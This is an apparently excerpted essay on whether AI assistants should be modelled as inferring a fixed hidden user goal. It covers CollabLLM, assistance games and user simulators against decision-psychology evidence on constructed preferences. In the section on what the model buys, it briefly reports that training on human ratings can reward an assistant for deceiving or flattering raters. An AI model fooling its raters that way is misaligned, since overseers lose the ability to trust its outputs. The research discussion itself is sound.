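# Whether a fixed hidden goal is the right model when users form their goals during a conversation

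## The hidden fixed goal as a model of what a user wants

Developers of AI assistants need a definition of success, both to train an assistant and to compare its versions. Most say that an assistant succeeds if users get what they wanted. Opening messages rarely spell that out, so researchers commonly assume that the user has a *latent goal*, which the assistant cannot observe and must infer. The *fixed-goal model* further assumes that a single latent goal exists before the conversation, that the conversation doesn't change it, and that success consists in meeting it.

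The fixed-goal model fits many requests. If someone asks for a morning train to Leeds but forgets to mention a nine o'clock meeting, the assistant can discover that requirement with one question. Other requests fit less easily. In an invented example, a user asks for help with a resignation letter. The assistant asks when her last day will be and whether she wants to give a reason. She replies that she likes the job but is exhausted by the end of every week. The assistant drafts a paragraph saying so and mentions that some people in her position ask for shorter hours before they leave. She asks how that would work. An hour after her first message, she has dropped the letter and wants to negotiate a four-day week. Her *initial goal*, what she wanted when the conversation began, was a letter, and her *final goal*, what she wanted when it ended, is a new arrangement with her employer. The fixed-goal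 model allows only one goal, so anyone who applies it here must pick one of these two or infer a third that underlies both.

### CollabLLM's formulation

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) states the hidden-fixed-goal model unusually clearly. The paper aims to correct language models' tendency to answer a vague request at once instead of finding out what the user wants. They tend to do this because developers mostly reward them for one reply at a time. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's project page.

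In this formulation, the user has an implicit goal, g. The conversation, t, is a series of turns, each made up of a user message and the assistant's reply. The assistant writes each reply using only the history (the messages so far) and never sees g. The aim is to maximise R*(t | g), the reward for the whole conversation given the goal. The same conversation can earn a high reward under one g and a low reward under another, so someone has to specify g before the conversation can be scored.

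R* scores whole conversations, while training has to assign credit to single replies. Wu and colleagues bridge the gap with what they call the multiturn-aware reward:

MR(m | h, g) = E[R*(t | g)]

Here h is the history, m is a candidate reply, and E is an average over the complete conversations t that might follow after m. A reply's reward therefore depends on the conversations it tends to lead to. Asking "what tone do you want?" produces no document, but it can still earn a high reward if the answer improves the later draft.

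Nobody can compute that average exactly, and Wu and colleagues approximate it in two places. They split the reward into a part that depends on the goal and a part that does not:

R*(t | g) ≈ R_ext(t, g) + R_int(t)

A program computes the extrinsic part, R_ext, by extracting the finished product from the conversation and comparing it with a reference solution for g. The intrinsic part, R_int, is an engagement score from a language model judge minus a penalty for length.

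Someone has to write the user's side of each possible continuation, and paying people to continue every conversation several ways would cost too much. Wu and colleagues instead used a *user simulator*, a second language model (GPT-4o-mini) prompted to play the user. They sampled three continuations for each candidate reply, looking two turns ahead, and then trained the assistant towards the replies that scored best.

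In their document task, g is one of 100 articles published on Medium. The simulator's prompt contains the article and describes it as something that "represents what the user considers satisfactory". The simulator also has instructions to be vague early on, make occasional mistakes, steer the chat back if it strays from the objective, and stop once the goal is met. At the end, a program compares the assistant's document with the original article using BLEU, a measure of how many short runs of words two texts share. So when a simulated user wants "an essay on climate change", the right answer is fixed, down to the wording, before the first message. The other two tasks also have fixed goals, but the model fits them more naturally because they consist of 600 programming problems, which unit tests can check, and 200 hard mathematics problems with known solutions.

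Across the three tasks, the trained assistants beat the best baselines by an average of 18.5% on task performance and 46.3% on a language-model judge's rating of interactivity. The gain in task performance was smallest on the document task, where a base model prompted to ask questions scored 35.0 on BLEU and the four trained versions scored between 35.2 and 38.5. A small gain is roughly what one would expect if many good articles could answer the same request but the assistant's article was scored against only one of them.

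Wu and colleagues also write that their simulator emulates users with "evolving needs", but in the simulation only the amount the user has disclosed changes. The goal document in the prompt stays the same throughout.

In their study with people, 201 participants chose a topic, jotted down answers to at least six planning questions, and then spent at least eight exchanges writing a document with an assistant. The instructions told them not to worry if the discussion departed from their plan. Afterwards they rated the document and the interaction. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. These results support the training method, but they give little support to the fixed-goal model behind it, because these participants had no goal document and judged the outcome by whatever they wanted at the end.

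Later evidence is less favorable to simulators of this type. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical assistants against different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. An assistant trained against a role-playing language model won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained version, no better than chance. One trained against a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1%. Both simulators worked from a fixed statement of intent, so the difference reflects how realistically they behaved and doesn't show what would happen if their goals could change.

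### The same move in assistance games

The fixed-goal model is older than chat assistants. An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working towards the same end when only the person knows what that end is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard version, building on an earlier "hidden-goal" model that treated the human as part of the environment and not as a player. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter, θ. Only the human observes θ, so the robot has to learn about it from what the human does.

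The hidden goal θ can be a single number or something much more complex. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for the block-building game Minecraft in which θ is a complete plan of a house that only the human can see. A correct block earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, so the reward tracks how many changes the building still needs to match the plan. There are about 10^400 possible plans, but each game has exactly one true plan, fixed from the start.

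### Three claims inside the model

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition combines three separate claims about the goal, θ. The goal exists before the interaction (*existence*), since the game begins with a random draw of θ before anyone acts. Nothing the assistant does alters the goal (*independence*), since the definition describes θ as "static", in contrast to the changing state of the world. Success means satisfying the goal (*authority*), since the players' reward is a function of θ. All three claims also apply to CollabLLM's g, although its authority is not quite total because R_int also counts the user's time and engagement.

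The claims can fail separately. Suppose the woman with the resignation letter had firmly decided to leave, and the assistant's remark about shorter hours changed her mind. Then existence holds but independence fails. Suppose instead that she arrived fed up, and "resignation letter" was just the first phrase that came to mind. Then existence is in doubt, and there is no definite goal for the other two claims to apply to. Or she might want the letter throughout, unaware that her contract lets her employer reclaim a bonus if she leaves before March. Her goal exists and doesn't change, but delivering the letter without comment may still not count as success.

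Researchers can easily assume by accident that a user has a goal from the start, because they take their goals from finished conversations. Suh and colleagues had a language model read recorded conversations and summarise what each user was trying to achieve. That summary became the simulated user's intent from the first turn, visible to the judge and hidden from the assistant. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) extracted intents for 199,249 recorded conversations in a similar way. The procedure is practical, but it gives the simulated user, at the start, a goal that was written after the original conversation ended. A summary of the resignation conversation might well read "wants to negotiate a four-day week". A simulated user with that brief would have the wish from the first turn, so the data would not include the hour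 in which the real user formed it.

Simulators are now judged by whether their goals stay independent of the conversation. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, describe a simulated customer who accepts a refund in store credit contrary to its assigned goal. They class this as a failure of "goal alignment" and train simulators to avoid it. Gul and colleagues likewise require a simulator to convey its assigned intent in full and without contradiction. These rules are reasonable, because if a simulator forgets a requirement, the assistant is blamed for not meeting it and the benchmark measures the wrong thing. But real customers do sometimes settle for store credit, because they are tired of arguing or realise that they shop there every week anyway. A simulator that can never settle cannot test whether an assistant treats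 these customers well.

### What the model buys

Researchers have good reasons to keep the assumption, the first being that it lets them measure whether the assistant helped. If g is known, a computer can check the assistant's work by comparing two texts, running unit tests or counting misplaced blocks, and it can do this many thousands of times during training. Without g, researchers must rely on the user's judgment, which is expensive to collect and which an assistant can sway by flattery. Laidlaw and colleagues object to the usual practice of training on human ratings because raters can be fooled, so the practice rewards deception. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the true θ, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling the human.

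The model also explains why an assistant should ask questions. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The human puts weight θ, between 0 and 1, on paperclips and 1 − θ on staples. If the robot thinks every value of θ is equally likely, it should make 50 of each, which is worth 50 whatever θ is, because 90 of one item is worth only 45 on average. If it can ask for θ first, it will make 90 of one item when the human clearly prefers that item and 50 of each otherwise, which raises its average reward to about 67.8. Knowing θ adds almost 18 to the average reward, so the robot should ask whenever the act of asking reduces the reward by less than that.

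Trained assistants behave much as this reasoning predicts. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) reused CollabLLM's document task, keeping the hidden task information and the scoring by overlap with a reference article. The assistant could ask, draft or finish at each step. After training, it asked in 32.7% of its moves on writing, where the request left most of the target unspecified, in 2.9% on coding, and never on mathematics, where the problem was already complete. Adding a bonus that kept questions frequent in all three domains lowered scores. In this model, a question is useful only to the extent that it recovers something the user already has. In the paperclip example, if the human has no settled view on paperclips and staples, there is no θ to report and the figure of 18 units has no meaning.

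### Goals, preferences and wants that have not formed

A goal differs from a preference, but the fixed-goal model treats them as the same thing. In ordinary use, a goal is something a person aims at, such as a finished letter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a comparison between items, as when a person prefers X to Y. Someone can have a goal but few preferences about how to reach it. The woman who wants a resignation letter may have no preference between a warm letter and a curt one until she sees both.

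A score such as R*(t | g) leaves no such gaps. Given a reference article, BLEU ranks any two drafts, including pairs that no user would think to compare. A latent goal in the technical sense is therefore more than a goal in the everyday sense, because it ranks every possible outcome. An experiment showing that people lack a stable preference between two options is evidence against such a ranking, but it does not show that they started without an aim.

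Gaps in a ranking also differ in kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that a full ranking sometimes lies behind an apparently incomplete one, and the person can discover it by observation or introspection. In other cases a person could fill the gap in several ways, and which way is "genuinely undetermined" beforehand. A gap may also be impossible to fill, as with a choice between the deaths of two acquaintances and the death of one friend. An *unstated* goal is one the user has but hasn't mentioned, like the nine o'clock meeting. A goal is *unformed* when several outcomes are still open and nothing about the user yet settles which it will be. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction and places CollabLLM among the systems whose simulated users have "hidden but fully formed goals".

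Librarians dealt with both unstated goals and goals still being formed long before chatbots. In 1968 Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, drew on interviews with reference librarians to describe four levels of need: a vague dissatisfaction, a conscious but rambling description of it, a formal question, and the question as the inquirer finally puts it to the library. Some of the cases look like unstated goals. For example, one request for a copy of *Aviation Week* turned out to be for a company proposal on commercial aviation, which a good librarian could discover by asking what the magazine was for. The first level is different. Taylor wrote that this need "will change in form, quality, concreteness, and criteria as information is added", and once the criteria can change, a librarian who asks questions is doing something other than retrieving an existing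 goal. Wu and colleagues cite this paper for the observation that users begin with an imprecise understanding of their own needs, but their formalism includes only that imprecision and not the change in needs that Taylor described.

The transcript of the resignation conversation fits either reading. She may have wanted shorter hours for months but assumed that nobody would agree to them, and felt able to say so only after the assistant's remark. Or she may have been unhappy in a way that leaving, a four-day week, a transfer or a long holiday could each have resolved, and chose shorter hours because the assistant happened to mention them. If the first reading is right, a better question in the opening minute would have saved her most of an hour. If the second is right, she had no earlier g for a question to uncover, and a question about transfers in that same minute might have led her to want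 a transfer instead.

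## Evidence that people construct preferences while being asked

On the second reading of the resignation conversation, the woman didn't want anything as specific as a four-day week until the assistant brought up shorter hours. Psychologists who study decisions think people often form preferences this way. They use *elicitation* to mean any procedure for finding out what someone wants, such as a question, a choice, a price or a draft to react to. A *constructed preference* is one that forms during elicitation and depends on how it is done.

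In 1990, the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler used an old joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate three views of preferences. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing till I call them". On the first view, people have values as they have a body temperature, and report them with some error. On the second, people know their preferences as surely as they know the multiplication table. On the third, they have no preferences to report until somebody asks. Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence fitted the third view best. Slovic's 1995 review of the field, *The Construction of Preference*, opens with their passage and reaches much the same conclusion.

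The fixed-goal model fits only users who resemble one of the first two umpires. CollabLLM's simulated user resembles the first, because its prompt contains a complete article and instructions to be vague about it.

Nobody can observe a preference without eliciting it, so most of the experiments elicit the same preference in two ways and compare the answers. *Procedure invariance* is the principle that equivalent ways of eliciting preferences should give the same ordering of options. Weight behaves this way, since comparing two objects directly on a pan balance gives the same order as weighing them one at a time on a kitchen scale.

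### Two bets in a Las Vegas casino

In the late 1960s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic noticed that people choosing between gambles focused mainly on the chances of winning and losing, while people pricing a gamble focused mainly on the sums of money. They reasoned that someone might therefore choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971) reports that they found this pattern in the laboratory. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) describes how they then took the experiment to the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas.

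A professional dealer ran the game with a computer and a roulette wheel. Forty-four people completed 53 games, among them seven Las Vegas dealers, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot. They first chose between bets in pairs and played the ones they chose. Later the same bets came up one at a time, and the players stated the lowest price at which they would sell each one. One of the pairs was:

- the *P bet* (P for probability): an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24;
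- the *$ bet*: a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

Both are worth nine chips on average:

P bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9

$ bet: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 158/12 − 50/12 = 9

A player could reasonably prefer either bet, depending on how they feel about risk. But they should want more chips for giving up the bet they prefer than for giving up the other one.

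Players who chose the P bet often put a lower price on it than on the $ bet they had turned down. Slovic reports that, for one pair, players chose the two bets about equally often but priced the $ bet higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the P bet, 87% priced the $ bet higher. The other pairs produced similar results. Across all ten pairs of favourable bets, players chose the P bet 229 times out of 484, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they priced the $ bet higher. Players made the opposite reversal, choosing the $ bet but pricing the P bet higher, in only 25 of 255 cases (10%). Careless answers would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided pattern, and Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that no reasonable assumption about error rates explains it.

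The rules also gave players no reason to bluff. After a player named a price for a bet, a spin of the roulette wheel generated a counter-offer. If the counter-offer was at least as high as the price, the player sold the bet for the counter-offer. Otherwise, the player kept the bet and played it. The stated price affected only whether the player sold the bet, not the amount received, so anyone who overstated a bet's worth would miss some good offers.

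Players might still have asked too much for bets out of a bargaining habit, or because they enjoyed playing. To check this, Lichtenstein and Slovic included ten pairs of unfavourable bets, which players would pay the dealer to take away. With these bets, overpricing would work against the predicted reversal. The reversal appeared anyway in 85 of the 112 cases where a player had chosen the $ bet. This result is less secure than the main one because the analysis left out 182 of the 530 unfavourable pairs, mostly cases where a player had priced one bet as good and the other as bad.

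The stakes were small. According to the original report, players picked the value of a chip themselves, and in 32 of the 53 games it was five cents, which made each of the two bets above worth 45 cents on average. Slovic's review gives the value as 25 cents, but players chose that in only three games. Inconsistency between a player's choices and prices can still cost the player money. Suppose a player prefers the P bet but values it at 8 chips and the $ bet at 20. Someone could sell the player the $ bet for 20 chips, swap it for the P bet, and buy the P bet back for 8. The player would then be 12 chips poorer and hold neither bet. Some of Lichtenstein and Slovic's earlier participants stuck to their answers even when this made them lose repeatedly.

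These results count against the fixed-goal model's *existence* claim, at least in its strong form, where a latent goal ranks every possible outcome. No single ranking can put the P bet both above and below the $ bet. The players did have a goal in the everyday sense, since they presumably wanted to win money, and the experiment gives no reason to doubt that. It also doesn't bear on *authority*, because nobody was trying to satisfy the players' goals for them. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched the bets in each pair for average value, and people may well have firmer preferences when one option is clearly better.

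### Trying to remove the effect

Economists had good reason to hope that the effect came from flaws in the experiments, because their theories assume that people have a stable ordering of options and choose the best one available. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen possible objections, including the suspicion that participants behave oddly when they know the experimenters are psychologists. They paid people according to their decisions, controlled for changes in wealth and task order, and let participants say that they were indifferent. They also tested whether bargaining habits explained the prices and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained.

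Slovic describes how other economists raised the stakes, with Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel increasing the face value of the payoffs and Reilly placing the money on a desk in front of each participant. Reilly found somewhat fewer reversals than Grether and Plott had, but still a substantial number. Reversals eventually faded in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic says Cox and Grether were among those who eradicated reversals there, while Collins and James (2015) credit them only with reducing the effect.

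By then researchers wanted to know which of two explanations accounted for reversals. A person's preferences might be circular, so that they prefer the P bet to the $ bet, the $ bet to some sum of money, and that sum to the P bet. Each answer could then be an accurate report. Alternatively, choosing and pricing might produce different valuations of the same bet, which would violate procedure invariance. Either explanation would be a problem for the fixed-goal model, even the first, because no score can represent circular preferences. But only the second suggests that the answer depends on how someone asks.

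Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated the two by adding a sum of money to the choices. Take the player who chose the P bet but priced it at 8 chips and the $ bet at 20. The experimenter picks an amount between those prices, say 14 chips, and offers it against each bet in turn. The player's two choices show what went wrong:

| 14 chips or the $ bet? | 14 chips or the P bet? | Diagnosis |
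|---|---|---|
| $ bet | 14 chips | Circular preferences |
| 14 chips | 14 chips | The price of the $ bet was too high |
| $ bet | P bet | The price of the P bet was too low |
| 14 chips | P bet | Both prices were wrong |

In the second row, for example, the player has said that the $ bet is worth 20 chips but gives it up for 14.

The experiment produced the usual rate of reversals, between 40% and 50%. Only 10% of the reversals involved circular, or intransitive, preferences. The other 90% were failures of procedure invariance. Overpricing of the $ bet accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. These results count against theories that had explained reversals as the product of intransitive preferences.

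"Overpricing" here means only that the price was too high compared with the person's choices. Slovic points out that it does not mean choices reveal the true preference and prices distort it. A defender of the fixed-goal model could still take that view and treat the players as examples of the first umpire, with real preferences that pricing measures badly.

Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, offer some support for this. They timed people's choices and found that those involved in reversals took significantly longer than others. They explain the results by proposing that people evaluate bets imprecisely and tend to overprice long shots. On this account, a weaker version of *existence* still holds, because people bring an approximate ranking of the bets to the experiment rather than an exact one. It is hard to say which elicitation method recovers that ranking,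 because choices are also biased.

### Why choosing and pricing disagree

The leading explanation for the overpricing is *compatibility*, the idea that people give more weight to a feature of an option when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices and payoffs are both amounts of money, so someone pricing the $ bet can start from the 79 chips and adjust downwards for the poor odds and the possible loss, and people tend to adjust too little. A choice between two bets offers no such starting point. Using the odds to set a price also takes an extra mental step, converting a probability into money.

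If compatibility causes the reversals, replacing the money payoffs with other prizes should reduce them. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tried this with prizes such as a week's pass to all the cinemas in town or dinner for two at a good restaurant. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%. This supports the explanation, though the remaining 24% suggests it isn't complete.

Preference reversals also occur without gambling. Tversky and colleagues offered people either $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but when asked for the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each payment, they named a higher sum for the later one 75% of the time. Schkade and Johnson used a computer to record what people looked at. When people produced reversals, they spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs while pricing than while choosing,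 but the share differed little when they were consistent.

Choices have a different bias, which Tversky, Sattath and Slovic called *prominence*. People give the most important feature of the options more weight when they choose than when they give other kinds of answer. In one of their problems, about 600 people die each year in traffic accidents in Israel, and the transport ministry is considering two programmes. Programme X would reduce deaths to 500 and cost $55 million a year. Programme Y would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. When people chose between the two, 67% picked X.

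Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing and had to fill in a value that made the two programmes equally attractive, a task psychologists call *matching*. Someone who writes $40 million for the missing cost of X evidently thinks X is worth that much when the alternative is Y, so they should reject X at $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of the people who did the matching task favoured X. Both groups had the same information about lives and money, and presumably much the same views about them, yet a clear majority favoured the expensive programme under one procedure and almost nobody did under the other.

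Tversky, Sattath and Slovic suggest that people look for a reason when they choose. "It saves more lives" is an easy reason to give to oneself and to others. Matching, in which people fill in a number, forces them to work out how much of one thing they would give up for another, so cost gets more attention. It isn't clear which procedure to trust, because people may neglect costs they care about when choosing, and matching may lead them to put a price on something they don't normally think of in those terms.

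Irwin and colleagues found the same conflict over more everyday benefits. They asked people to choose between better air quality and an upgraded computer, and to put a cash value on each. In 41% of cases, people chose the air quality but put the higher price on the computer. Something similar could happen to the woman with the resignation letter. She might say she would rather have Fridays off than a raise, but name quite a small raise when asked how much would make up for working Fridays. An assistant that asked only one of these questions couldn't tell from her answer that the other might lead to a different plan.

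Both biases count against *existence*, and they are harder to explain with a fixed-goal model than random error is. If people reported their preferences with random errors, an assistant could ask several times and average the answers. Averaging ten prices would not remove the bias in pricing, because the bias would recur each time. But the highway problem compares different groups of people, so it can't show that any one person would have given both answers. Disagreement between two procedures also doesn't show whether people had no earlier preference or had one that at least one procedure measured wrongly.

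*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combines 812 estimates of people's attitudes to risk from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. The best single predictor of an estimate was the method researchers used to obtain it. Method accounted for 37% of the explainable variation in how quickly extra money loses its appeal, 36% in how strongly people respond to changes in probability, and only 9% in overall optimism or pessimism about the odds.

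Imai and colleagues warn against reading these figures as proof of cause and effect, because studies that use different methods may also differ in other ways. They also discuss whether some of these measurements reflect the difficulty of the task. For example, Oprea found that people's usual insensitivity to probabilities also appears in equally complicated tasks that involve no risk. If so, some apparent preferences result from people struggling with a hard question, and are neither preferences they already had nor ones they constructed when asked.

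### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

In the experiments so far, researchers changed the form of the question. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) kept the form and changed a number that people had in mind when they answered. They first asked whether a person would buy something at a particular price, then measured the most that person would pay. The first price, or *anchor*, was arbitrary, and in some cases came from the person's own social security number. For example, one person might be asked about paying $70 for a box of chocolates and another about paying $20. People given higher anchors were willing to pay more. Ariely and colleagues ran six experiments of this general type, with familiar products and with simple experiences such as listening to an annoying sound.

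The word "coherent" in the title refers to the finding that after people had put a value on one thing, they valued related things sensibly in comparison with it. In an invented example, a shopper who has seen a high number might offer $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine and $50 for a better one, while a shopper who has seen a low number might offer $12 and $20. Both think the better bottle is worth about two-thirds more. Anyone who saw only one shopper's offers would conclude that the shopper had a clear idea of what wine was worth. Ariely and colleagues argue that the pattern is not a rational response to information, that experience with a product does not reduce it, that markets do not necessarily reduce it, and that it is not limited to cash prices.

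This tests *existence*, with mixed results. The money value of the wine seems to come from the procedure, but people may already have believed that one bottle was better than the other. The experiments also bear on *independence*, because an earlier question changed what people were later willing to pay. Finally, the experiments weaken the argument that a user had a fixed goal because all their messages in a finished conversation fit together. The later messages would also fit together if the user had built consistently on an accidental starting point.

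The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the effect, which later studies have often found to be smaller. The blog post *Replicating anchoring effects* collects several of these studies. Bergman and colleagues used the original design with six common goods and found a weaker effect. Alevy, Landry and List found none in a field experiment with peanuts and collectible sports cards. Tufano also found none when people said how much they would have to be paid to drink an unpleasant liquid.

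In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the experiment with annoying sounds and failed to confirm the size of the original effect. They used the case to argue for caution about first findings in general. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada. They argued that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones and that Maniadis and colleagues were wrong to call them a failure to replicate.

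A meta-analysis of 53 studies shows the overall effect better than any of these individual disputes. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Maniadis reports a moderate correlation between the anchor and the price people then state, smaller than the early studies found. Financial incentives made no discernible difference. The effect was weaker when people were selling and when the anchor was of a different kind from the thing they were valuing. It was stronger when the anchor was not random.

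That last result matters because a non-random number may carry information. Someone who assumes that a suggested price reflects what other people pay has a good reason to move towards it, so the move doesn't show that they constructed a preference. The average over all 53 studies is therefore probably larger than the effect of a purely arbitrary number. Anchoring still looks real, but it moves prices by a moderate amount, so these studies don't show that people have no idea what things are worth to them before someone asks.

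### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Other experiments examine what people believe about their own choices. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly switched the faces, and asked people to explain why they had chosen the one they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. In the other cases, many gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they had never made. Johansson and colleagues called this *choice blindness*. The effect is weaker for opinions that people care about. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wenbin Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed between a third and a half of the switches in a later study of moral and political attitudes.

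Choice blindness is weaker evidence for constructed preferences than it may seem, because a person could have preferred the first face when choosing it and then lost track of which one it was. The face study does cast doubt on whether people's explanations are a reliable guide to their preferences. This is a practical problem for an assistant that infers a goal from the reasons users give, but the study doesn't directly test any of the three claims.

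Follow-up studies come closer to testing *independence*. Wu describes one in which false feedback about which faces people had chosen carried over into their later choices, and another in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. In both, people's beliefs about what they had said influenced what they wanted next. An assistant could accidentally have the same effect if it summarised a user's wishes wrongly and the user didn't correct it.

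The economics paper *Does choice change preferences* argues that the wider psychological research cannot settle whether choosing changes preferences, because the experimental methods have flaws, the choices are hypothetical and the options are unlike those that economists study. One difficulty is that people tend to choose things they already liked, so choosing the same thing again is weak evidence that the first choice changed their preferences. False feedback avoids this problem because it steers people towards the option they turned down. It does not answer the objection about hypothetical choices, and people have little at stake in which of two strangers' faces they prefer.

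Wu (not the Wu of CollabLLM) applied the method to rating AI responses. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two responses to the same message, and they usually treat each choice as a report of a stable preference. Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of responses. On four of the 20 trials, the page that asked participants to justify their choice showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

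In one trial, the question was why Lucifer is known as the morning star. The participant picked a response explaining that people had associated the planet Venus with the devil. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

Most of the undetected swaps were less dramatic. Wu had language models sort the justifications by which response they described, without telling the models which participants had noticed the swap. In 42 of the 200 trials (21%), the participant gave reasons that fitted the swapped response, as in the Lucifer case. In 71 trials, the reasons were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". In 69 trials (34.5%), the reasons fitted the response the participant had originally chosen, even though a different one was on the screen.

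In total, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swap, either by objecting at the time or by describing it in a questionnaire afterwards. Nine of them described it only in the questionnaire. Wu also cites pupil-size measurements from another study, which suggest that some people register a switch without reporting it. Some participants may have noticed that something was wrong and blamed the website, or decided that it wasn't worth mentioning.

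Wu argues that this makes no difference to developers, because a person who notices a wrong label and keeps quiet leaves the same wrong label in the data. That is a fair point about training data, but it isn't evidence that people lack preferences. The 21% who adopted the swapped response's merits are more informative on that question than the 91% who didn't object.

The study has other limitations. Participants could see only one response while they wrote their justification, whereas many professional rating tools keep both on the screen. Ordinary rating tasks often require no written reasons, which could make detection easier or harder. The sample was also small. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many of their choices were probably close calls, and people easily lose track of choices they hardly cared about.

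The 69 trials in which people kept describing their original choice are evidence that those participants formed a preference when they read the two responses, and that they kept it despite a false statement about what they had preferred. The trials can't show whether participants had that preference beforehand. Most of them probably didn't have one on a question like why Lucifer is called the morning star.

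## Telling a discovered want from a constructed one

A *discovered preference* is a preference or disposition that a person already had and comes to recognise. For example, someone who tries an oyster for the first time may dislike it so much that no way of asking would have changed their answer. From the outside, a discovered preference can look just like a constructed one, since in both cases a person who had no answer now has one. The difference matters because an assistant can be wrong about a want that already exists, whereas its questions and suggestions help shape a want that is still forming.

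### Preferences that come out with practice

The economist Charles Plott made the best-known case that preferences exist before people are asked to choose. His *discovered preference hypothesis*, set out in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), is that each person has coherent preferences, but unfamiliar tasks and weak incentives can hide them. With enough experience and enough at stake, people make choices that reflect those preferences. On this view, the Las Vegas reversals would be beginners' mistakes. Braga and Starmer (2005) explain in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* that such results would be errors in the preferences people state and would not contradict the standard theory of what they prefer.

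If Plott is right, reversals should fade as people gain experience, and in some experiments they did. The clearest case is Chu and Chu (1990), *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*. When participants' choices and prices conflicted, the experimenters led them through a cycle of trades that lost them money. Participants quickly stopped contradicting themselves, even on new pairs of bets.

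It is less clear that the losses revealed a preference. Someone who chose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet can stop the losses by lowering that price or by choosing the $ bet instead. Both changes work regardless of which original answer was closer to what the person wanted, so consistent answers afterwards don't show which preference the person had before the losses, or whether they had one.

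Later experiments show a little more about what people learned. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes an experiment by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren in which the lesson carried over to hypothetical bets on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. The main change was that people priced the $ bet lower. Cherry and Shogren later got similar results just by telling people about the losses, and people also priced other long shots lower. These people may have realised that they had been overvaluing long shots, or they may have picked up a rule of thumb about never asking much for one.

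*The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996) used repeated auctions with immediate feedback, which is closer to what Plott had in mind. The usual reversals appeared in the first round. After five rounds, people's bids generally agreed with their choices, and the predicted reversals no longer outnumbered the opposite kind. People who priced bets individually, outside an auction, gave similar results at first but different ones by the fifth round, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the change.

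However, the auction itself may have produced the agreement. In a second-price selling auction, the person who asks the least sells at the second-lowest asking price. Suppose five people ask 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 chips for a bet. The market price is 6, although the middle asking price is 8. Sellers who aren't sure what the bet is worth may take 6 as a hint and ask for less next time. Loomes and colleagues call this *shaping*. They expect it to affect the $ bet more, because its large prize makes a wider range of prices seem reasonable. The price of the $ bet would then fall faster than that of the P bet, and reversals would decline even if nobody had discovered anything. In Cox and Grether's auctions, people's asking prices did follow earlier market prices.

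Loomes and colleagues removed this bias by setting the market price at the median bid or asking price. Their 175 participants traded in groups of five or seven, with six rounds of buying and six of selling for each bet, and then chose between the bets. The $ bet gave a 19% chance of £18 and the P bet an 81% chance of £4. Based on selling prices, 49 people made the predicted reversal in the first round and 10 made the opposite one. By the sixth round, 42 made the predicted reversal and 19 the opposite one, so reversals were more evenly split, but their total had risen from 59 to 61. Based on buying prices, the counts barely changed, from 39 and 10 to 41 and 12.

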